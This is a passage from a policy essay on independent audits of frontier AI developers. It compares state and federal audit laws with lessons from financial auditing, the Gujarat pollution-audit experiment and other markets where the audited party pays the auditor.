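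These are the right subjects to study first, but the study was small. A committee approved $25,000 for it, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *JCOTS* (2026). That is less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues expect even a basic audit of one frontier developer to cost.

Connecticut created a pilot programme for IVOs. Fathom noted that companies can use the programme's certificates as evidence in court, which gives them some legal weight, unlike California's. This is a cautious start, and it will work best if the opposing party can find out what the IVO examined, who paid it and what it did not test.

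The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 has an earlier deadline than any of these laws. It gives developers until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, a year before the Illinois duty begins. But the accord doesn't define independence, while Illinois at least forbids financial interests between the developer and the auditor, and pay that depends on the audit's result. A developer could therefore meet the accord's deadline by hiring a firm with close ties to it, and the public would have no agreed test for objecting.

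### The main measures compared

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard? | The developer, on subjects the state lists | Working groups help the state identify standards | The developer, above a federal minimum | Congress sets the benefit-and-risk test; IVOs propose methods for approval |
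| Who chooses the auditor? | The developer | Presumably the company; covered audits need a registered auditor from 2029 | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays? | The developer; pay can't depend on the result | Presumably the company buying the audit | The developer; pay can't depend on the result | Presumably the developer |
| What may the auditor see? | Necessary materials, unredacted | Presumably what the company agrees to show | Necessary materials, staff and systems | The same, throughout the year |
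| Who checks the auditor? | No designated overseer | The Government Operations Agency; the accountancy board for accountants | No designated overseer | The Under Secretary, who can revoke the licence |
| What follows from a bad finding? | A redacted report; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations | The company receives the report | A redacted report; fines of up to $1 million a day for violations | A required response; possible suspension of the model if danger is imminent |

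None of these measures creates a full regulatory market. The IVO assessment comes closest, because IVOs would devise their own methods for meeting a goal the government sets. But the Under Secretary would have to approve those methods, and the Secretary could still stop a model.

### Questions of fact behind the designs

Whether these arrangements will work depends largely on six questions that evidence can help answer.

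1. Does inspection by a public overseer make private auditors more accurate? The FRONTIER Act would provide one for IVOs, but Illinois has none for its auditors.
2. Do auditors report fewer problems when the audited company chooses and pays them? Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both accept that arrangement, and their ban on pay linked to results doesn't stop a developer from hiring someone else next year.
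3. Can outsiders tell a strict auditor from a lax one, and does a lax one suffer for it? California can strike auditors off its register, and the Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence, but only if someone notices the bad work.
4. How often do certifiers miss dangers that later kill people or cause great damage, and why? A certifier's good record on common, minor faults may say little about how it handles rare disasters.
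5. Under what conditions do private certifiers find as many serious faults as government inspectors? The answer matters most for the IVO assessments, which would do work that a public agency could do itself.
6. Can current methods show that an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, or only that it followed its own procedures? If they can show only the second, the Illinois audit is about as much as a law can usefully demand for now, provided that enough competent auditors exist to do it.

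## Is financial auditing a good model?

Advocates of private AI auditors often cite accounting as a model. Brundage and colleagues would copy the PCAOB, and the Transparency Coalition expects AI auditors to behave like accounting firms. Private firms have carried out compulsory financial audits for a very long time, and for almost 70 years no American public body regularly inspected those firms.

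### How an audit of company accounts works

A company's managers must follow published accounting rules when they write its accounts, which state what the company earned, owns and owes. In the United States a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes most of these rules under the authority of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock market. The rules determine, for example, when a company that sells a three-year software subscription may count the money as revenue.

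The auditor looks for evidence that the accounts follow the rules. It helps that bookkeepers enter every transaction at least twice. If a company sells $1,000 of goods on credit, its revenue rises by $1,000 and so does the amount that customers owe it. An auditor who doubts the revenue can ask the customers whether they owe the money and later ask the bank whether the cash arrived.

Auditors check only a sample of a company's records. They first decide how large an error would have to be to matter to a reasonable investor, a threshold called materiality. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $5 million for a company that earned $100 million before tax. Suppose customers owe the company $200 million. The auditor checks invoices worth $10 million and finds that they overstate what customers owe by $50,000, or 0.5%. If the other invoices are similar, the total error is about $1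 million, well below the threshold. The auditor would also allow for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and might treat a smaller error as material if it hid a crime or turned a loss into a profit.

Finally, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The opinion offers "reasonable assurance", which means a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. Managers who forge documents can sometimes fool even a careful auditor. A clean opinion also doesn't mean that the company is well run or that its shares are worth buying.

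### A compulsory audit in private hands

After the crash of 1929, Congress wanted to stop companies from using false accounts to sell shares, and some senators wondered whether government should do the auditing. Arthur Carter, who led New York's society of accountants, told a Senate committee in 1933 that private accountants could do it. He answered "our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants.

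Congress sided with Carter. The Securities Act of 1933 required companies that sold new securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. It also let investors sue the accountant over material errors in certified accounts, unless the accountant could show it had investigated reasonably. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and let it require annual audited accounts from companies listed on stock exchanges.

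Accountants gained customers who had to hire them. The SEC could discipline accountants for misconduct, but the profession did most of the regular checking of their work. From the 1970s, the large firms reviewed one another.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy trading company, kept debts and losses out of its accounts by moving them into supposedly independent partnerships. Accounting practice at the time allowed this if outsiders controlled a partnership and put up at least 3% of its capital. Some of Enron's partnerships failed that test, and its chief financial officer ran others himself. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, cutting its past profits by nearly $600 million. It went bankrupt the next month.

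Enron's auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. In February 2001 Andersen's partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Enron's aggressive accounting and the possibility that Andersen's fees from Enron would reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. Soon afterwards Andersen removed Carl Bass, an internal expert, from Enron matters. Bass had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Enron had complained about him.

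The $25 million Enron paid for the audit alone gave Andersen's Houston office a strong reason to keep Enron happy, even without the consulting fees that people often blame. The profession's own checks also failed. Within weeks of the bankruptcy, the accounting firm Deloitte completed a routine review of Andersen and gave it a clean report.

Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

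### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. Its largest change was to create the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit corporation that writes auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and disciplines them. The SEC appoints its board and approves its rules and budget. Fees on listed companies and brokers pay for it, so it doesn't depend on the accounting firms it inspects for money. It must inspect firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and others at least every three years, and publish a report on each inspection.

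The Act also barred auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients, such as bookkeeping, designing financial computer systems and managing the client's internal audits. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years, though the firm can stay for decades. A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial job at the client.

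An audit committee of directors who are independent of management now chooses the auditor and sets its fee. The company still pays, but the executives whose figures are being audited no longer formally control the contract. Those executives must personally certify the accounts. Managers must assess the company's financial controls, and at larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on them.

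The Illinois AI law has few of these protections beyond its bans on financial interests and on pay that depends on the result.

### Wirecard

Europe had its own version of most of these rules by the time Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020. The accounting firm EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade, but that month it refused to approve the latest ones because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion in Asian bank accounts existed. The money almost certainly did not exist. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY hadn't asked a Singapore bank directly about cash it supposedly held, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. Asking the bank directly is one of the most basic steps in an audit.

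Neither public nor private oversight did well. After press reports of fraud at Wirecard in 2019, Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists. A private body that checked suspicious accounts for the government reportedly had one employee on the case. Germany later gave BaFin direct responsibility for such investigations. The head of the public agency that oversees auditors lost his job after admitting he had traded Wirecard shares while his agency was looking into EY's work. In 2023 that agency fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients.

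### What inspectors find in audits

Wirecard had a large, well-known auditor and a public overseer, so having both is not enough. But we can't tell from one scandal whether inspection makes auditors better on average. The PCAOB's own measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor approved the accounts, or the company's financial controls, without enough appropriate evidence. In 2025 the PCAOB examined parts of 780 audits by 143 firms (Jha 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). Deficiency rates fell sharply at most kinds of firm.

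| Accounting firms | Deficient audits, 2024 | Deficient audits, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| The six largest US firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Other US firms with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign members of the large global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

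These rates don't describe all audits, because the PCAOB mostly inspects audits that look risky and chooses only some at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). A deficiency also doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, the profession's own association, reports that only one of 312 inspected audits led to corrected accounts. That total matches the number inspected at the six largest firms, where about 39 audits were deficient.

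That can mean that inspectors are objecting to paperwork, or that the accounts happened to be right even though the auditor hadn't done enough work to know it. Both are probably true of some audits. The second kind of failure would matter a great deal in an AI safety audit, because people would be relying on luck for the system to be safe.

Some people doubt that the improvement is real. George Kramer, a former PCAOB lawyer, suggests in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) that the inspectors may have become more lenient. If the Big Four had continued their earlier trend, about 14% to 17% of their audits would have been deficient in 2025, not 8%. Kramer estimates a 1 in 14,000 probability that chance explains the fall from 2024. EY's rate fell from 28% to 5%, which the firm credits to a $1 billion investment in technology and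 staff. The dates on the four firms' final reports also span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer thinks some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but he concedes that he is speculating, since the process is confidential.

The other rows of the table make the cause of the improvement less clear. Smaller American firms also improved, though they have much less political influence than the Big Four. Foreign members of the global networks got slightly worse, although the PCAOB inspected them too. If the inspectors had relaxed their standards for everyone, those firms should also have improved. The longer record does suggest that the measure depends partly on the inspectors. The Big Four's rate was 12% in 2020, 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement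 for large audit firms this year* (2025). Their work seems unlikely to have worsened that much between 2020 and 2022 and then improved that much between 2023 and 2025.

Academic studies avoid this problem by using other measures. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, some in countries that allowed PCAOB inspections and others in countries that refused them. Auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might go out of business and reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox's *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017) found that when inspectors criticised a firm's audits of financial controls more often, the firm then judged more clients'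 controls inadequate, including those of clients whose accounts were wrong, and charged higher fees.

*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020), by Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett, uses the fact that the PCAOB's system came into force for different companies at different times. As it did, share prices began to react more strongly to those companies' profit announcements, apparently because investors trusted the figures more.

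Together, these studies are fairly good evidence that public inspection improves private audits. None of them shows how many frauds inspection prevented, and all of them cover the PCAOB before its recent upheaval.

### An overseer under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Erica Williams, the chair, left in July 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) describes her as "forced out". In 2025 the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits before she left and five afterwards, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026). Her permanent successor, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor.

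The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's (PCAOB) budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before, and its chair's pay fell by 52% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending*, 2026). In November the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). In August the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026). It has also proposed loosening a rule on accounting firms' quality controls that has not yet taken effect, and its staff will less often recommend naming the audited company when an auditor settles a disciplinary case (Gibson Dunn, *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026*, 2026).

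Supporters of these changes have serious arguments. Christina Ho, a former board member, objects that the PCAOB's budget grew by 40% between 2022 and 2025 and that its inspectors concentrated on procedure. She notes that deficiency rates rose while companies corrected their accounts less often, and she would prefer to move the board's powers to the SEC. But whoever is right about the PCAOB, an overseer can evidently become much less active within months without any change in the law that created it. If AI certificates got their credibility from a similar body, their value could change just as quickly.

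The PCAOB's legal position is also uncertain. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that the SEC must be able to dismiss board members freely, leaving them little protection from political pressure. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held that the SEC can't use in-house judges to impose civil penalties for securities fraud, because defendants have a right to a jury. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) notes that the ruling raised doubts about many other agencies' penalties. Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog’s Future at Risk After Supreme Court’s SEC Ruling* reports that the PCAOB has its own hearing officers, whom the SEC has compared to its in-house judges.

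An anonymous accountant is challenging the PCAOB's funding, appointments and disciplinary hearings in court. In June 2026 an appeals court refused to let the accountant keep using a pseudonym, but it didn't decide the constitutional questions (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026)). The board argues that it counts as part of the government for the accountant's claim about delegating power to private bodies, and that SEC supervision would be enough even if the board were private (PCAOB's *Defendants Memorandum in Support of Its Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025)). Ryan (2026) argues that the limits in *Jarkesy* should apply to private regulators too. Congress could avoid much of this trouble for an AI overseer by letting it inspect auditors and publish its findings, and leaving fines to the courts.

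### Where the comparison breaks down

Financial auditors apply settled accounting rules, and AI has no equivalent. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue for compulsory AI audits under government oversight, but they acknowledge that AI has no universally accepted auditing standards. Competent accountants will usually agree on whether a sale belongs in this year's revenue, while competent AI auditors might disagree completely about whether a model's safeguards against biological weapons are good enough.

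Accountants didn't have settled rules in 1933 either. Many of today's accounting and auditing rules came later, some in response to scandals. In 1938 investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets of McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, didn't exist. American auditors generally didn't have to inspect a client's inventory or write to its customers until after that discovery. So a legal duty to have audits can come before good standards and help to produce them. But learning from failures would be more dangerous with AI, because some AI failures could kill people, while the accounting failures cost money.

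The lack of double-entry records is harder to fix. A company's customers and banks keep their own records of its dealings, so a dishonest company has to deceive or recruit them. But most of the evidence about an AI model's training, testing and internal use is held by its developer. When a developer rents computing power, an auditor could partly fill this gap by comparing the cloud provider's records with the training runs the developer disclosed. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomes the FRONTIER Act but wants developers to keep records as events happen, because otherwise oversight starts too late.

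Sampling also works less well for AI models than for financial accounts. An invoice for $10,000 can't overstate revenue by more than $10,000, so an auditor can estimate how much the unchecked invoices could overstate it. Suppose an examiner randomly picks 10,000 of the requests people send to an AI model and finds no dangerous answers. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. Across a billion requests, that would mean about 300,000 dangerous answers, and one of them might be enough to cause serious harm. People who want to misuse the model will also keep trying until they find a request that works, so an examiner can learn little about them from a random sample.

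Even accountants struggle to judge estimates. Ho and Flook report that testing an estimate was one of the two most common sources of deficiencies in 2025 at BDO and Grant Thornton, the two smallest of the six largest firms. Accounts contain many ordinary transactions as well as estimates, whereas a judgement that an AI model is acceptably safe is almost entirely an estimate.

Annual accounts describe a year that has ended, so an accurate audit opinion on them stays accurate. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or people use it differently. Customers deciding whether to trust a model need to know about the version they would use.

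Financial audits and AI audits also benefit different people. Investors want accurate accounts because they are risking their own money. They own the company that pays the auditor, they can sell their shares, and they can sue. Someone who falls ill because a terrorist used an AI model has probably bought nothing from the developer and had no say in its choice of auditor. A developer's investors care about lawsuits and bad publicity, but they may accept a risk that falls mostly on strangers.

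Finally, accounting failures are easier to remedy than some of the harms AI could cause. A company can correct its accounts, and courts can make companies compensate investors for some of their losses, but nobody can recall a stolen model from every computer that holds a copy, or undo an epidemic. The difference is one of degree, since correcting Enron's accounts didn't give its employees their pensions back.

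Financial auditing is therefore a better model for some AI audits than for others. The Illinois compliance audit checks past conduct against a written text, much as a financial audit does. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessment is closer to predicting whether a bank will fail, which financial auditors don't promise to do.

### What AI auditing can borrow

Confidential access is the most useful feature of financial auditing to copy. Accountants read contracts, board minutes and payroll records that competitors would want to see, then publish an opinion without revealing them. Brundage and colleagues note that access to AI developers' secrets currently depends on individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. They add that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the auditors' work. A law can replace those negotiations with a standard right of access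 and a matching duty to keep secrets.

Auditors also have duties that don't depend on what the client wants. An American auditor who finds a likely illegal act must make sure the client's audit committee knows about it. If the act is material and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor must report to the full board, which then has one business day to tell the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must. The FRONTIER Act would give IVOs a similar duty when they find an imminent catastrophic risk. Extending that duty to serious lies or concealment would help, because an auditor may discover that a developer hid a training run long before anyone can tell whether the model is dangerous.

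Inspecting the auditors is also worth copying, although an AI overseer wouldn't need to be as large as the PCAOB. The PCAOB's 2025 budget of about $400 million paid for enforcement, standards and the oversight of brokers' auditors as well as inspections. An overseer that covered the audits of six large AI developers could review every audit every year. Its inspectors would need the auditors' records, however. American accountants must keep their working papers for seven years, which lets an inspector see what evidence the auditor had when it signed. A state that isn't ready to create an overseer could impose that duty on AI auditors now, so that a future inspector could check the first audits as well as the later ones.

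## Does being paid by the audited company corrupt the audit?

Even when an overseer can read an auditor's working papers, the auditor's next contract usually still comes from the company it audits. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $10 million in future fees from an AI developer and then finds a serious fault. If the auditor thinks reporting the fault would make the developer 50 percentage points more likely to hire someone else, it would expect to lose $5 million in fees by reporting it.

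Leaving the fault out is risky too. If someone exposed the omission, penalties, lawsuits and lost clients would cost the auditor $100 million. The auditor puts the chance of exposure at 2%, so leaving the fault out costs an average of $2 million. Because it also gains the auditor $5 million, an auditor that cared only about money would keep quiet and come out $3 million ahead. Reporting the fault would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 5%, where the average cost of keeping quiet exceeds $5 million.

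That break-even point equals the extra chance of dismissal times the future fees, divided by the loss from exposure. Different reforms change different numbers in this formula, as the table shows. The figures are illustrative.

| Arrangement | Average cost of honesty | Average cost of leniency | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | $5 million | $2 million | Leniency |
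| Random assignment cuts the extra chance of dismissal to 5 points | $0.5 million | $2 million | Honesty |
| A ban on consulting removes $6 million of the future fees | $2 million | $2 million | Neither |
| A fixed term protects half of the future fees | $2.5 million | $2 million | Leniency, narrowly |
| Back-checks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | $5 million | $10 million | Honesty |
| A licence that government can revoke raises the loss from exposure to $300 million | $5 million | $6 million | Honesty, narrowly |

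Illinois bans pay that depends on the audit's result, but the ban doesn't change these numbers, because the $10 million comes from future contracts. Heavier penalties also deter only up to a point, since an auditor can't lose more than it owns. For a firm worth $20 million, the break-even chance of exposure would be 25%.

Auditors that charge nothing have a similar problem. According to Brundage and colleagues, philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most of today's AI assessors. Even if an assessor is funded by donations, a developer could deny it access to future models.

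The calculation leaves out conscience and professional pride, which keep many people honest even when honesty is against their interests. Finding out how often auditors give in requires evidence.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1995 farmers there went to court because factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court responded by requiring highly polluting plants to have outside audits in addition to the regulator's own inspections.

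On paper, the scheme had more safeguards than the Illinois AI law. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a certificate renewed every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about $800, but plants could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Manufacturers asked the court to scrap the scheme, complaining that the regulator never used the reports. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the regulator to make sure the data didn't "collect dust in the archives", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School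 (2016).

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, report a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers left the ordinary rules in place at 240 plants, chosen at random, and changed four things at the other 233:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
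- **Payment.** A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat fee of about $900 per plant. Plants under the ordinary rules said they paid about $480 on average.
- **Back-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20% of the readings at the same spots, typically about ten days later.
- **Bonuses.** In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

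Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the ordinary rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the repeat readings put the figure at 59%. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors who made up a number seem to have chosen one that was legal but not suspiciously low. They reported some plants as much dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a figure cost less than measuring one.

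Across all pollutants, auditors under the ordinary rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

The plants also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' own research network, reports a 28% reduction. Duflo and colleagues measure it as 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water pollution, with no clear effect on air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings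 were genuine.

More honest audits hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. Those plants probably cut the most because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its power, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit.

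### Why the parts can't be separated

The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a government changed only who pays. The researchers introduced the reforms as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. They also expected some parts to fail if introduced alone. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a central fund just pays for the most lenient one. Random assignment won't help much if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor can collect a higher fee and still invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant.

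Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, but did not jump at ordinary plants, which suggests the bonuses had an effect. Back-checks seem to have mattered too, since auditors who had recently had one at an ordinary plant reported more accurately at other ordinary plants. The researchers didn't randomise either comparison, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

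Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, mainly from lower pollution. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

### What Gujarat did afterwards

The regulator's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and didn't introduce any until 2015. Since then, software has assigned auditors at random, and plants have paid a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reported that the new guidelines also required someone to double-check auditors' work. But in 2019 officials were still reading the reports at their desks without revisiting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which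 helped fund the experiment. A former official explained that the regulator had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions.

India's national auditor, the CAG, later examined 26 of the reports, covering 2017 to 2019. *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 review, describes mismatches between auditors' air samples and the regulator's own data. Only six of the reports estimated the total amount of air pollution a plant emitted, and five of those estimates were wrong. The public couldn't read any of the reports. These findings don't prove that auditors had gone back to lying, since pollution varies from day to day and some of the errors look like poor technique. Back-checks could have shown whether they had, but there were fewer people to do them after the state abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts in 2018.

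Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but kept self-certification. In August 2025 the national government went further, issuing rules that require random assignment of environmental auditors across India (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Random assignment is the part of the Gujarat experiment that software can do cheaply. Government inspectors keep their existing role, and their findings prevail if an auditor disagrees. The rules leave fees to later guidelines. They also require a designated agency to monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties don't yet include the experiment's repeat visits, which need inspectors.

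### Car inspections, bond ratings and factory audits

Gujarat's auditors faced little supervision and often charged less than the cost of an honest audit, so auditors elsewhere might behave better. But studies of three other markets, none of them a randomised experiment, suggest that auditors there face similar pressure.

Many American drivers must have their cars' emissions tested, often at a private garage. Drivers want their cars to pass, though other people breathe the exhaust. Thomas Hubbard's *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (1998) found evidence that private inspectors in California tended to help cars pass, even though a garage that also does repairs could profit by failing them. Hubbard's *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) suggests a reason, finding that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car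 than to one that had failed it.

Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Because the state restricted prices, garages couldn't easily compete by charging less, and leniency was one of the few other ways to attract customers. A fixed fee for AI audits could therefore encourage leniency if developers still chose their auditors.

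Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, used to charge investors for their ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P made the change. S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged issuers, but its ratings rose to match Moody's after it began charging them too.

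S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where the temptation to be generous was greatest. S&P may have been too strict before, but a general correction wouldn't easily explain that pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from more recent work comparing an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

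The evidence on competition between rating agencies is less settled. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn's *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) found that where a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting which companies would default. But Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) found no link between Fitch's share and higher ratings once they allowed for differences between industries. The car tests are therefore stronger evidence than the ratings studies against Fathom's claim that competition between verifiers drives a race to the top.

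Clothing brands and other large buyers often require audits of working conditions at their suppliers' factories. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit. They also reported fewer when the same person had audited the factory before, or when the team had less training. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the data don't capture, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The finding about repeat visits suggests that an auditor's familiarity with a factory can also weaken an audit, regardless of who pays.

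### Bias without intent

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, 2006) argues that deliberate corruption, in which an auditor knows the truth and chooses not to report it, is only a small part of the problem. Most auditors think of themselves as honest, but people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, usually without noticing. The bias also builds up over time, because an auditor who accepted a doubtful practice last year can't object to it this year without admitting a mistake.

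Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Moore described an experiment on this in *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002). They gave 139 professional auditors the same ambiguous accounting cases, asking some to imagine that the company had hired them and the rest to imagine that they worked for another business dealing with the company. Those who imagined being hired by the company were on average 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules, although they had no fees at stake. The effect could be smaller in real audits, which involve reviews and legal risks that a short exercise lacks, or larger, because real auditors spend months with their clients and depend on them for income.

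If much of the bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will achieve less than the calculation suggests, because auditors who believe their own reports don't expect anyone to expose them. Removing the auditor's stake in pleasing the company should work better. Clear standards also help, because they leave little room for wishful thinking. Auditors have much more room for it when judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough than when reading a pollution meter or checking whether a developer ran a promised test. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessments would therefore be more vulnerable to unconscious bias than the compliance audits in Illinois, even if the same people did both.

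### What the remedies would cost

Random assignment could send a biology specialist to a developer whose main weakness is computer security. Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems, and each change exposes trade secrets to more people. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they need a long time to understand a client.

The pool of auditors may also be small. Connecticut's pilot allows at most five IVOs, according to Weil, and conflicts of interest could rule out several of them for any one developer. Developers could be allowed to reject one name from a shortlist, but auditors would then compete to avoid rejection. South Korea has tried a different compromise for financial audits. Under a rule that first applied in 2020, many listed companies choose their own auditor for six years, and then the regulator chooses one for the next three. Companies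 keep some choice, but an auditor hoping to be hired when the company chooses still has a reason to please it.

**A pooled levy** ends direct payments from developers to auditors. If six developers each spent $10 billion a year on research and development, a levy of 0.1% would raise $60 million a year. At $300,000 per person, that would pay for 200 auditors. This would be a large increase, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised bodies that assess frontier AI. But if the fees are set too low, auditors will skimp, as they did in Gujarat. Auditors on a flat fee also keep whatever they save by doing less, so the levy should pay for back-checks too. An industry association that controlled the fund could quietly withhold work from a strict auditor.

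**Payment by users** suits information that customers can keep to themselves. Investors who bought bond ratings could share them for free, and cheap photocopying is one common explanation for why rating agencies started charging issuers instead. An AI auditor that sold its findings to business customers would have to hide them from everyone else, including the public. Customers' interests also differ from those of the people a model might endanger. A bank would pay to learn whether a model gives its staff wrong answers, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the model helps terrorists.

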